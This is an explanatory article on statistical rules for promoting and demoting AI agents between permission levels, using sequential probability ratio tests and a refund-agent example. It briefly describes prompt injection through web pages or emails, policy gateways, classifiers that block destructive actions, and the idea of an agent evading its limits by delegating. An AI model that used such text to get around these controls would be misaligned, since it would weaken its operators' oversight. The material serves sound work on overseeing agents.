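# Sequential Tests for Expanding and Revoking AI Agent Permissions

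## How AI agents are given and lose permissions

An AI agent often starts with a person reviewing everything it does. Its operator eventually has to decide whether to let it act alone and, if its work later gets worse, whether to put it back under review. Both decisions suit a sequential test, which is a statistical test that analyses data as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough for a decision.

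An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions. It acts through tools, which are programs or services it can call, such as a web browser, a customer database or a payment system. A customer-service agent at an online shop might look up an order, draft a reply and issue a refund.

A permission is anything the operator allows the agent to do. The shop might give its agent the refund tool but not the tool that deletes accounts, or access to the order database but not the payroll files. It might also cap the size of a single refund. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) lists similar limits: which resources an agent may touch, which actions it may take, how many it may take per hour or day, how large any one transaction may be, and how much total damage its actions may do.

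Being allowed to act without asking anyone first is also a permission, and it can vary independently of the others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. That agent has a great deal of autonomy, though it can do very little. An agent with dozens of tools can do far more, but it has little autonomy if it checks with its user before every step. A permission level therefore has to specify which actions the agent may take and how much human review each one requires. Moving an agent to a level with less review is a promotion, and moving it to a level with more review is a demotion.

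### From suggesting to acting alone

Graded scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work; the levels of driving automation are a better-known example. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate the scale with an example in which the same agent is asked at each level for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

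A user acting as operator plans the work and opens the browser, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page on request. A collaborator drafts a plan and divides the tasks with the agent, and can take over the agent's share at any moment. A consultant gives direction and feedback, but the agent plans and does the work. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that the user marked in advance as needing consent. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

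The scheme's central argument is that an agent's level is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can still ask before each action, and a weak one can safely run alone on a narrow task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction using the term "allowed autonomy", and rates the agent together with the software and organisation around it. If that is right, a high benchmark score is not enough to determine an agent's level. Someone has to choose it, preferably using evidence from the setting where the agent works.

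A single trust level for a whole agent is often too coarse, because the same agent may be good at one job and poor at another. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) assigns a level to each skill. At "shadow", the agent drafts actions that nobody executes. At "assist", a person approves each draft first. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person checks a fraction of the results. At "full", the agent acts freely, subject to later audit. A sales agent can qualify leads at "full" while negotiating contracts at "shadow", even on the same call. Some actions, including legal commitments and large refunds, always require human approval, however good the agent's record is.

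Tracking each skill separately makes it harder to judge the agent statistically, because each skill's record grows more slowly than a single record for the whole agent would.

### How software enforces a level

Telling an agent to stay within its permission level is weak protection. The model may fail to follow the instruction, or an attacker may hide a contrary one in a web page or email that the agent reads (prompt injection). Ordinary software around the model therefore usually enforces the limit. One method is to isolate the agent's tools in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the company's coding agent, calls sandboxing safe but laborious because someone has to configure every new capability.

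*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a fuller arrangement built on AWS products. Every new agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, however well it did in testing, where it can see two tools and may only read and list. The second tier adds write operations, and a person approves the risky ones. In the third tier, the agent can execute and modify, and the system flags anomalies for review. The top tier gives full access, and people audit the agent's actions afterwards.

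When the agent tries to use a tool, quick filters first look for known attack phrases, passwords or keys in the request, and destructive operations. These filters run inside the agent's own process, so AWS treats them only as a first pass. The call then goes to a gateway outside that process, which checks it against written policies for the agent's current tier. The gateway refuses anything that no policy permits, and a single "forbid" policy overrides any number of permits. It also leaves forbidden tools off the list it shows the agent, so the agent is unlikely to try calling them.

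Promotion and demotion are edits to these policies. An agent on probation has a "forbid" policy covering every tool that writes, executes or deletes. The system removes this policy to promote the agent and restores it to demote the agent. The model and its prompt can stay the same, although after a serious drop in safety the system also reinstalls the last version of the agent known to be stable. In an emergency, the system can apply a single policy that denies everything, which typically takes effect within seconds. If one agent hands a task to another, the lower of their two tiers applies, so an agent cannot escape its limits by delegating.

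All this makes changing an agent's level quick and easy. Knowing when to change it is harder, and AWS relies on a weighted score over the agent's last 50 actions to decide.

### How people grant autonomy in practice

The best data on how users supervise AI agents come from Anthropic and mostly cover coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which removes these requests, in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching the agent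 and stepping in.

That reading is plausible, but there are others. As Anthropic notes, some of the rise may come from people eventually changing a default they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions are also presumably those for whom the agent worked well, so the curve doesn't necessarily show what an average user would do after the same amount of practice.

The same study also looked at nearly a million individual tool calls by other companies' agents built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67% of calls) than for the simplest ones (87%). The percentages are best treated as rough estimates, because Claude assigned the labels and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data.

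Newer figures raise doubts about the value of these approvals. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users have written standing rules that allow certain commands, and nearly all of those users have rules broad enough to allow practically anything.

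Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and the company was testing its own product. So 13.6% is probably a poor guide to how an engineer behaves with a live database. Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, which stayed the same throughout.

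On 14 August the company made the classifier the default reviewer for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code automatically loses some autonomy and goes back to asking the person.

Most users have had a cruder choice than a scale of levels suggests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites Michael and Roesner, who compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they could barely inspect. People seem to loosen an agent's settings out of familiarity and fatigue, and nothing in Anthropic's data indicates that they count its errors first.

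Keeping an agent at a low level of autonomy does not guarantee safety. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both of the autonomy levels it compared. The level affected the form of the failure, how far the harm spread and whether anyone could undo it. Human review is still important for catching failures, and promoting an agent to a higher level removes some of that review. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) credits human review with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability.

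### Slow promotion, fast demotion

Several closely similar proposals from 2026 would replace habit with explicit rules. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a framework for teams that mix people and AI, states their common idea most plainly: "Promotion is slow and evidence-based. Demotion is fast and low-friction." Bara reasons that organisations under pressure to produce will keep increasing delegation, so promotion should be harder than demotion. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval.

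*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets permissions separately for each skill, as Larsen and Moghaddam do, and gives formulas for changing them. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system in use on a major cloud provider's network, where agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents without human involvement. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended, and would automatically demote an agent if, for instance, a model upgrade made a tracked metric worse.

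| Scheme | What promotion requires | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Moghaddam | A person raises the skill's level | Fixed code may lower it after a severe regression |
| Weber and Taneja | A low and falling rate of human corrections, plus a recorded human authorisation | Too many corrections, or inputs too unlike the familiar ones |
| Bara | Several work cycles with few errors and no critical one, plus confirmation that the team can carry out the new checks | One critical error, two bad cycles in a row, or too little capacity for checking |
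| Cloud Security Alliance | Five gates, including approval by named owners | Any significant incident at the top level |
| Malik | Sustained performance on several metrics | Too many failures in one category of incident |
| AWS | A score that stays high over the whole window | A safety score below its floor, or a detected attack |

Many of these schemes rely on human sign-off to promote an agent, but the two designs from people who run cloud platforms, AWS and Malik, use performance metrics instead.

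Hardly any of the proposals state how often their rules would promote or demote an agent wrongly. Most do limit the agent's own errors, meaning actions that a competent reviewer would have rejected, or some proxy for them. But a rule based on the agent's record can still promote a poor agent after a lucky month, or demote a good one after an unlucky week and send its work back to reviewers. Weber and Taneja give no probability for either event. Bara concedes that the cycle counts and error bounds in *HAIF* are reasoned estimates that still need calibration, and Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how outcomes should change a skill's level, except for severe regressions.

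*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) is a rare exception. It gives a rule for deciding which tasks an AI workflow may answer and which must go to an expert, with a proof that the result meets the organisation's quality requirement at a stated level of confidence. The proof covers any number of expert evaluations fixed in advance, so it does not cover an operator who checks a growing record every morning and promotes the agent the first time it looks good enough.

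*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission level can stop being appropriate even though nobody has changed the agent. This also complicates demotion, because the operator may have no warning except the agent's record.

An organisation that adopts such a scheme still has to decide how much evidence of good work justifies a promotion, and how soon to end the reduced review that follows if the agent's work shows signs of deteriorating.

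## Promotion as a hypothesis test, and what simple counting rules achieve

A promotion rule uses a record of reviewed actions to decide whether to give an AI agent more permissions. The record is only a sample, so the decision can be wrong by chance. Statisticians handle this problem with a hypothesis test, which uses a sample to choose between two statements about a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Here, that quantity is the agent's error rate, the long-run share of its actions that are errors.

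The null hypothesis in a promotion test is that the agent is unfit, meaning that its error rate is at or above some intolerable rate. This hypothesis stands until the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. The alternative hypothesis is that the agent is fit, with an error rate at or below some good rate. The operator should choose both rates before looking at the record.

The test can go wrong by promoting an unfit agent (a false promotion) or by refusing a fit one (a missed promotion). Textbooks call these type I and type II errors, terms that are easy to confuse with the agent's own errors. Alpha is the highest probability of a false promotion for any unfit agent, and beta is the highest probability of a missed promotion for any fit one. Among unfit agents, one exactly at the intolerable rate is the most likely to be promoted, so a test that limits its chance to 5% also limits the chance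 for any worse agent to at most 5%.

Error rates between the good rate and the intolerable rate form the indifference zone, where the test's guarantees don't apply. Every practical test needs such a zone, because narrowing it always requires more reviews. Telling an agent with a 4.9% error rate from one with a 5.1% rate would take something like 100,000 reviewed actions, and few operators would care about the difference.

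### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop has an agent that proposes refunds, and a staff member approves each one before the money goes out. The shop wants to know whether the agent can pay refunds by itself. It would be content with an agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong (the good rate) but could not accept one that gets 5% wrong (the intolerable rate). It sets alpha at 5% and beta at 10%. The two 5% figures are unrelated, since the intolerable rate is a share of refunds and alpha is a chance that the test gives the wrong answer.

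The sample-size arithmetic is simplest if every refund has the same chance of being wrong and mistakes are independent. Real agents don't fit these assumptions neatly, because one misread returns policy can make a whole batch of refunds wrong. The shop also learns less from a run of near-identical orders than from the same number of varied ones. Sample sizes that assume independent mistakes are therefore best treated as minimums.

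If the shop presumes that the agent is fit and refuses promotion only on evidence against it, a short record will rarely block an unfit agent, though this presumption may seem fairer. Say the shop reviews ten refunds and finds one wrong. An agent at the good rate produces at least one wrong refund in ten about 9.6% of the time, which is too often to reject "this agent is fit" at the usual 5% level, so the shop promotes the agent. An agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong would pass this test 91% of the time. With no reviewed refunds, every agent would pass.

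If the null hypothesis is that an agent is unfit for promotion, an agent with a short record keeps its current permissions, because promotion requires evidence of fitness. Alpha limits the chance of removing human review from an agent that still needs it.

### What alpha does not measure

An alpha of 5% means that, before anyone has seen its record, an unfit agent has at most a 5% chance of being promoted. This is different from the chance that an agent is unfit given that it passed, which also depends on how many of the tested agents are unfit.

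Suppose 100 refund agents take a test with an alpha of exactly 5% and a beta of exactly 10%. If 90 are fit and 10 are unfit, the test promotes an average of 81 fit agents and 0.5 unfit ones. If only 10 are fit, it promotes an average of 9 fit agents and 4.5 unfit ones, so about a third of the promoted agents are unfit even though the test hasn't changed. This matters for a shop that keeps adjusting prompts and submitting new versions until one passes, since most of its candidates may be poor.

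Alpha also doesn't directly measure the risk that the agent's next action will be wrong. An agent with a 1% error rate has a 1% chance of getting its next refund wrong, whether the shop tested it with an alpha of 5% or 0.1%. Passing the test doesn't keep the total number of mistakes low either. If that agent pays 1,000 refunds on its own, the shop should expect about ten wrong ones.

### How many clean actions are enough?

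The most common counting rule promotes an agent after some number of clean actions (those in which the reviewer finds no error), often ten. An agent with a 5% error rate gets each refund right with probability 0.95, so its chance of getting ten right in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, well above the shop's limit of 5%.

To find a long enough run, let r be the intolerable rate and N the number of clean actions. An agent at rate r has a probability of (1 − r)^N of producing N clean actions in N attempts. Setting this equal to alpha and solving gives

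N = ln(alpha) / ln(1 − r),

rounded up to a whole number. For an alpha of 5% and an intolerable rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the shop needs 59 clean refunds. A 5% agent has a 4.8% chance of producing them.

For small r, N is roughly 3/r, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 60 for the refund agent, which is close to the exact value. Conversely, N clean actions rule out error rates above roughly 3/N with 95% confidence.

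Taneja and Weber (2026) use the exact formula in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* to criticize the ten-approval rule. They also proposed the Digital Apprentice, and their company sells software that counts approvals in this way. They calculate that ten clean approvals cannot rule out error rates as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. An agent that gets a quarter of its actions wrong still has a better than 5% chance of getting ten in a row right.

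That 25.9% is easy to misread as the chance that the eleventh action will fail. Taneja and Weber point out that the simple estimate of the error rate after ten clean actions is zero. Someone who began by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would put the chance that the eleventh action fails at one in twelve, or about 8.3%. Ten clean approvals are therefore decent evidence that the agent is not terrible, but poor evidence that it meets a 5% standard.

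### Allowing a few errors

Requiring 59 clean refunds limits false promotions, but a good agent with a 1% error rate has only a 55% chance of meeting that requirement. The rule would miss 45% of such agents, and the shop wanted to miss no more than 10%.

No clean-run length meets both error limits. Keeping beta at 10% requires a run of ten or fewer, because a 1% agent has more than a 10% chance of making an error in a longer run. Keeping alpha at 5% requires a run of 59 or more. The popular ten-approval rule therefore stays within the shop's limit for missed promotions but far exceeds its limit for false ones.

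The shop can meet both by reviewing more refunds and forgiving a few mistakes. For each number of errors the rule allows, there is a smallest sample that keeps alpha at 5%:

| Rule | Chance of promoting a 1% agent | Chance of promoting a 5% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 refunds, no errors | 90% | 60% |
| 59 refunds, no errors | 55% | 4.8% |
| 93 refunds, at most 1 error | 76% | 5.0% |
| 124 refunds, at most 2 errors | 87% | 5.0% |
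| 153 refunds, at most 3 errors | 93% | 4.9% |

The last rule is the smallest fixed-size test that meets both of the shop's limits. It allows three errors in 153 refunds, an observed rate of about 2%, although the shop considers an agent unfit only at 5%. The allowed rate is lower because an unfit agent can make few errors by luck. If the shop promoted any agent with an observed rate below 5%, it would promote agents with a true rate of 5% almost half the time.

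An agent with a true error rate of 3% is in the indifference zone, and the 153-refund rule promotes it about 32% of the time. If the shop finds that too high, it can lower the intolerable rate, which would require more reviews. It could also raise the good rate to 2% to miss fewer middling agents, but the test would then need more than 300 refunds.

A fixed sample also wastes some reviews. If four of the first 30 refunds are wrong, the agent has already failed, and the remaining 123 reviews cannot change the result. An agent with 150 clean refunds has likewise already passed. The shop can stop early in both cases without changing either probability, but stopping merely because the record looks good can change them.

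### Starting again after an error

Many operators count clean approvals instead of running a single test on a fixed batch. They reset the counter to zero whenever a reviewer finds an error, and promote the agent when the counter reaches N. Because the agent gets unlimited attempts, any agent capable of N clean approvals in a row will eventually be promoted. The rule is therefore not necessarily stricter than a test that allows some errors, even though one error erases all earlier progress.

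The 4.8% figure for 59 clean refunds applies to a single batch of 59. If the count restarts after each error, an agent with a 5% error rate has about a 19% chance of promotion within its first 118 refunds. The chance rises to roughly 73% by the 500th refund and 94% by the 1,000th, which a busy shop might reach in a few weeks.

The average wait has a simple formula. Let p be the chance that an action is clean. To reach a run of N, an agent must first reach a run of N − 1 and then take one more action. That action completes the run with probability p and otherwise sends the agent back to zero. If m(N) is the mean number of actions needed, then

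m(N) = (m(N − 1) + 1) / p.

Starting from m(0) = 0 and applying this repeatedly gives

m(N) = (1 − p^N) / ((1 − p) × p^N).

For N = 59, an agent with a 1% error rate waits about 81 actions on average, and one with a 5% error rate waits about 392. The rule separates the two only by how long they wait, and shorter runs barely separate them. With ten in a row, the average wait is about 11 actions for the 1% agent and 13 for the 5% agent. An agent that gets a quarter of its actions wrong waits about 67.

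Taneja and Weber propose thresholds for this kind of counter based on how much harm each class of action can do. The first four columns below are theirs, with their policy's tolerable failure rate used as the intolerable rate. The last column applies the same formula to a better agent.

| Intolerable rate | Examples of actions | Clean run required | Mean wait for an agent at that rate | Mean wait for an agent at a fifth of that rate |
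|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Editing documentation, running tests, reading | 29 | 202 | 40 |
| 5% | Ordinary shell commands | 59 | 392 | 81 |
| 2% | Changing business logic or software dependencies | 149 | 965 | 204 |
| 0.5% | None; a stricter option for operators | 598 | 3,807 | 819 |
| 0% | Accessing credentials, deploying software, deleting a repository | Never | – | – |

By this standard, a flat rule of ten approvals requires between a third and a fifteenth of the evidence needed. The bottom row has a different justification. Taneja and Weber would never let an agent take irreversible actions unattended, because a clean record does not make them reversible. The grouping is a proposal; their own software applies a single threshold to every class that can be promoted.

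They say promotion takes the several hundred approvals in the fourth column, which they think an operator could plausibly manage for frequent, low-stakes actions but not for rare ones. That seems too pessimistic about good agents. The column shows how long an agent exactly at the intolerable rate would wait, and such an agent should not be promoted at all. A fit refund agent needs about 81 approvals on average, which is much more manageable. But every number in the column is finite, so an agent at the intolerable rate would eventually be promoted.

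Allowing one attempt at 59 clean refunds keeps alpha below 5% but denies promotion to almost half of the agents at the good rate. With unlimited attempts, those agents eventually pass, but so does every unfit agent that stays in the queue long enough.

Taneja and Weber consider replacing the hard reset with a running estimate of the error rate, so that one error would raise the estimate without erasing the earlier record. They also consider pooling evidence across similar resources. Either change would shorten the wait. They currently prefer the simple counter because it keeps each permission's record separate and lets an auditor reconstruct every decision by counting. Neither advantage limits false promotions.

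They also acknowledge that actions a reviewer approved are biased evidence of how the agent would behave without a reviewer. They add that an operator testing many permissions at a 5% alpha should expect some false promotions.

### Cycles and windows

Some promotion schemes count periods of work instead of individual actions. In *HAIF*, Bara recommends at least three low-error work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. The promotion rule sets no minimum number of actions per cycle, so five cycles could contain five actions or five thousand.

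Bara's own example shows how little evidence there can be. A six-person software team delegates three API endpoints (pieces of code that let programs exchange requests) to AI in a two-week cycle, and a person reviews each one before delivery. At that rate, five cycles would produce 15 endpoints over ten weeks. Fifteen clean results would not rule out error rates up to 18%, and an agent with a 5% error rate would produce them 46% of the time.

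The same team delegates five unit tests (small programs that check other code) per cycle and, after a missed error, decides to check 25% of them by hand. Eight such cycles would take 16 weeks and yield about ten hand-checked tests, giving about the same 25.9% bound as the ten-approval rule. Automated checks add some evidence, but how much depends on which mistakes they can catch.

Larger cycles solve the problem of scarce evidence, but they make it matter whether the error threshold applies to all cycles pooled or to each one separately. Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds per cycle for five cycles, and the threshold is an observed error rate below 5%. If the team pools the cycles, an agent with a true error rate of 5% passes about 47% of the time. If the agent must pass every cycle, its chance falls to 1.6%, while an agent with a true rate of 1% still passes about 98% of the time. *HAIF*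 requires an error rate below a threshold, which could mean either, so a team adopting the rule should decide which to use.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja) measures human corrections over windows of consecutive outputs. The correction rate must be at or below a limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the operator has a validated automatic scorer, enough of the agent's outputs must also meet a quality threshold. The paper does not specify the window size or the correction limit.

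Requiring improvement can work against good agents. Taken literally, the formula never promotes an agent with a perfect record, because its corrections cannot fall below zero. An agent whose work is consistently good also has little room to improve.

Suppose each window has 50 refunds, the limit is one correction per window, and the reviewer corrects exactly the wrong refunds. With the limit alone, an agent with a constant 1% error rate passes a given window 91% of the time, and one with a constant 5% error rate passes 28% of the time. Adding the improvement condition lowers those figures to 27% and 22%. The rule now hardly distinguishes the two agents, because passing depends mostly on a lucky window following an unlucky one.

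Repeated checks make the problem worse. The first comparison is possible after the fourth window, and two more follow by the sixth, after 300 refunds. By then, the 5% agent has a 52% chance of having met the correction criteria at least once, compared with 61% for the 1% agent. The scorer, or the person who must authorise each promotion, could still stop a bad promotion, but the correction rate helps them little. Dropping the improvement condition, or applying it only to agents that started badly, would probably improve the rule.

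### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

A medical pilot in Utah follows a public schedule for reducing human review. Nolla Health's AI system prescribes topical acne treatments to adults, including both first prescriptions and refills. It uses facial images and structured clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily. In the third stage, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

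The legal basis is the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which requires the company to follow the safety protocol in its proposal. The parties can amend the proposal if all sign. The agreement relaxes certain state rules for 12 months without endorsing the technology. It also allows the company to share de-identified patient data with outside auditors for statistical validation.

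If each patient counts as one prescribing decision, 100 clean reviews would exclude error rates above 3.0% with 95% confidence, and 500 would exclude rates above 0.6%. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and then about 10% of later ones at random. If the first 250 were all clean, that would exclude error rates above 1.2% for that class.

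Clean runs may be rare, however. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real-world cases. If the disagreement rate were 4%, the chance of 100 reviews with no disagreements would be 1.7%. Four disagreements in 100 reviews would not rule out rates of up to 8.9%, and 20 in 500 would not rule out rates of up to about 5.8%.

Some of those disagreements would presumably be between two acceptable treatments, so the true error rate could be much lower. Someone has to decide before the reviews begin which disagreements count as errors and how many are too many. ASCO AI in Oncology defines the stages by numbers of patients and gives no error limit for moving between them. A schedule that advanced after 100 patients regardless of what the physicians found would have an alpha of 100%, even though physicians had reviewed every prescription.

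## The sequential probability ratio test for promotion

The shop's fixed test can stop before refund 153 only when the remaining reviews could not change the result, even if the record already strongly favours one hypothesis. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) does not set the number of reviews in advance. After each review, the shop promotes the agent, refuses to promote it or reviews one more refund, depending on how strongly the whole record favours one hypothesis over the other.

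The statistician Abraham Wald designed the test in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019), and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It was first used in industrial quality control. Promotion fits the problem Wald described in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), in which an investigator chooses between two actions and can decide how much risk of each wrong choice to accept.

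### Turning the record into a score

The test compares how well two error rates explain the record: the good rate g and the intolerable rate r. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record at rate g divided by its probability at rate r. For c clean actions and e errors, it is

likelihood ratio = ((1 − g) / (1 − r))^c × (g / r)^e.

With error rates of 1% and 5%, each correct refund multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. A ratio of 18 means an agent with a 1% error rate is 18 times as likely to produce the record as one with a 5% rate.

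It is easier to keep a running sum than a running product, so the test normally uses the natural logarithm of the ratio. This log-likelihood ratio is the agent's score:

score = 0.0412 × (clean refunds) − 1.609 × (wrong refunds).

The score starts at zero. One error cancels about 39 clean refunds because errors distinguish the two kinds of agent much better than clean refunds do. The unfit agent is five times as likely to make an error, but both kinds get at least 95% of refunds right.

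### Where the boundaries come from

The shop promotes the agent when the likelihood ratio reaches an upper boundary B and refuses promotion when the ratio falls to a lower boundary A. The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give the full argument, which is short, for Wald's values of A and B.

Take any record that ends in promotion. Its likelihood ratio is at least B, so a fit agent at the good rate is at least B times as likely to produce it as an unfit agent at the intolerable rate. This holds for every such record, so it also holds for their total probability. Let a be the test's actual probability of a false promotion and b its actual probability of a missed one. Then

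1 − b ≥ B × a.

The same argument applied to records that end in refusal gives

b ≤ A × (1 − a).

If the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, both would be equalities. Putting in the desired alpha and beta and solving gives B = (1 − beta)/alpha and A = beta/(1 − alpha). The shop therefore promotes when the log of the ratio reaches ln((1 − beta)/alpha) and refuses when it falls to ln(beta/(1 − alpha)). With an alpha of 5% and a beta of 10%, these thresholds are ln 18 ≈ 2.89 and ln 0.105 ≈ −2.25.

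The argument holds however many reviews the shop has done. It already covers checking the score after every refund, so the shop can look as often as it likes, provided it acts only at the boundaries.

The score usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, which statisticians call overshoot, so Wald's boundaries control the two probabilities only approximately. The inequalities guarantee that a is at most alpha/(1 − beta) and b is at most beta/(1 − alpha), which for the shop are 5.6% and 10.5%. A shop that needs a strict 5% limit on false promotions can raise the upper boundary to ln(1/alpha), or 3.00. Ville's inequality also justifies this boundary, and a flawless agent needs only two extra reviews to reach it.

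To get the odds that the agent is fit, the shop would have to multiply the ratio of 18 at promotion by the odds before the test, which depend on what share of its candidates are fit. The ratio alone does not mean that the odds are 18 to 1.

### The refund agent's test

A staff member doesn't need logarithms to run the test. The score depends only on the number of clean refunds and the number of errors, so the shop can work out every decision in advance:

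| Errors so far | Promote at refund | Refuse if the latest error came at or before refund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | – |
| 1 | 111 | – |
| 2 | 151 | 25 |
| 3 | 191 | 65 |
| 4 | 231 | 105 |

Each further error raises both limits by 40 refunds. A single error never leads to refusal, even on the first refund, because it lowers the score only to −1.61.

Suppose the agent's only error is on refund 30. The score climbs to 1.20 over the first 29 refunds, then drops to −0.41. By refund 40 it is almost exactly zero again, so one error in 40 refunds is not evidence for either hypothesis. At refund 71, where a flawless agent would have earned promotion, the score is 1.28. It passes 2.89 at refund 111, and the shop promotes the agent. If refund 20 had been wrong as well, the score after refund 30 would have been −2.06, just above the refusal threshold, and promotion would have come at refund 151 at the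 earliest.

A counter that restarts after each error and requires 59 clean refunds in a row would have promoted the same agent sooner, at refund 89. But that counter never refuses an agent, so an unfit one can continue until it has a lucky run. The SPRT's lower boundary prevents this only if refusal is final for that version of the agent. If the shop lets an agent with a 5% error rate restart the test after each refusal, for up to ten attempts, the agent's chance of promotion rises from 5% to about 40%.

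### How many reviews the test needs

The number of reviews varies from one run to the next, but its average has a simple approximation. Wald's identity states that the average final score equals the average number of reviews multiplied by the average change in score per review. So

average reviews = average final score / average change per review.

For an agent with a 1% error rate, the score changes by an average of 0.99 × 0.0412 − 0.01 × 1.609, or 0.0247, per review. If the test ends exactly on its boundaries with the intended probabilities, the average final score is 0.90 × 2.89 − 0.10 × 2.25, or 2.38. Dividing the average final score by the average change per review gives an average of about 96 reviews. For an agent with a 5% error rate, the average change is −0.0413 and the average final score is −1.99, so the test takes about 48 reviews on average.

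These figures are too low because they ignore overshoot. Promotion always follows a clean refund, which moves the score by only 0.04, so the score barely passes the upper boundary. Refusal always follows an error, which lowers the score by 1.609 and leaves it at about −2.8 on average, well below the lower boundary. Adding up the probabilities of all possible records gives exact averages of 105 reviews for the 1% agent and 62 for the 5% agent.

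The same calculation gives the actual error probabilities. The test refuses 6.0% of agents at the good rate, fewer than the 10% the shop allowed, because the records that end in refusal contain more evidence than the boundary requires. It promotes 5.03% of agents at the intolerable rate, barely over the limit.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* puts the average saving over a fixed-size test at 50% or more in many cases. Against a flat 153 reviews, the shop saves 31% on a 1% agent and 60% on a 5% agent. But it is fairer to compare the SPRT with a fixed test that ends as soon as its result is certain:

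| True error rate | SPRT: chance of promotion | SPRT: average reviews | Fixed test: chance of promotion | Fixed test, ended once certain: average reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 105 | 93% | 149 |
| 2.5% | 49% | 124 | 47% | 126 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 62 | 4.9% | 79 |

The two tests have about the same error rates, but the SPRT needs 30% fewer reviews for the 1% agent and 22% fewer for the 5% agent. These savings are worthwhile, though smaller than the figure usually cited.

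### Why no other test does better at the two rates

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that the SPRT minimizes the average number of reviews among all tests whose probabilities of false and missed promotion are both no higher than its own. This is true both for an agent at the good rate and for an agent at the intolerable rate, provided the SPRT's boundaries lie on either side of its starting point.

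The theorem assumes that actions are independent, the error rate stays constant and each hypothesis specifies a single exact rate. The MIT notes call the result surprisingly strong. No other test with the same error probabilities can use fewer reviews on average for unfit agents, even if it uses more for fit ones.

The reason becomes clearer if every review and every wrong decision has a cost. The cost of past reviews can't be recovered, so the next step should depend only on the evidence so far, which the likelihood ratio fully summarizes. It is better to do another review while the ratio lies in some middle range, and to decide once it leaves that range. Wald and Wolfowitz showed that, for any initial probability that the agent is fit, every SPRT minimizes the expected total cost for some set of costs. A test that made no more mistakes and needed fewer reviews on average at either rate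 would have a lower expected cost for some initial probability, which would contradict this result.

The 1948 proof accounted for overshoot, which Wald's earlier argument for the test's efficiency had ignored. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof*, give a more elementary proof for the special case of a coin that favours either heads or tails by the same known amount. The SPRT then reduces to tossing until one side leads by a fixed number. They draw any strategy as a coloured grid of heads and tails, then change it a few squares at a time into the fixed-lead rule without increasing a weighted total of mistakes and tosses.

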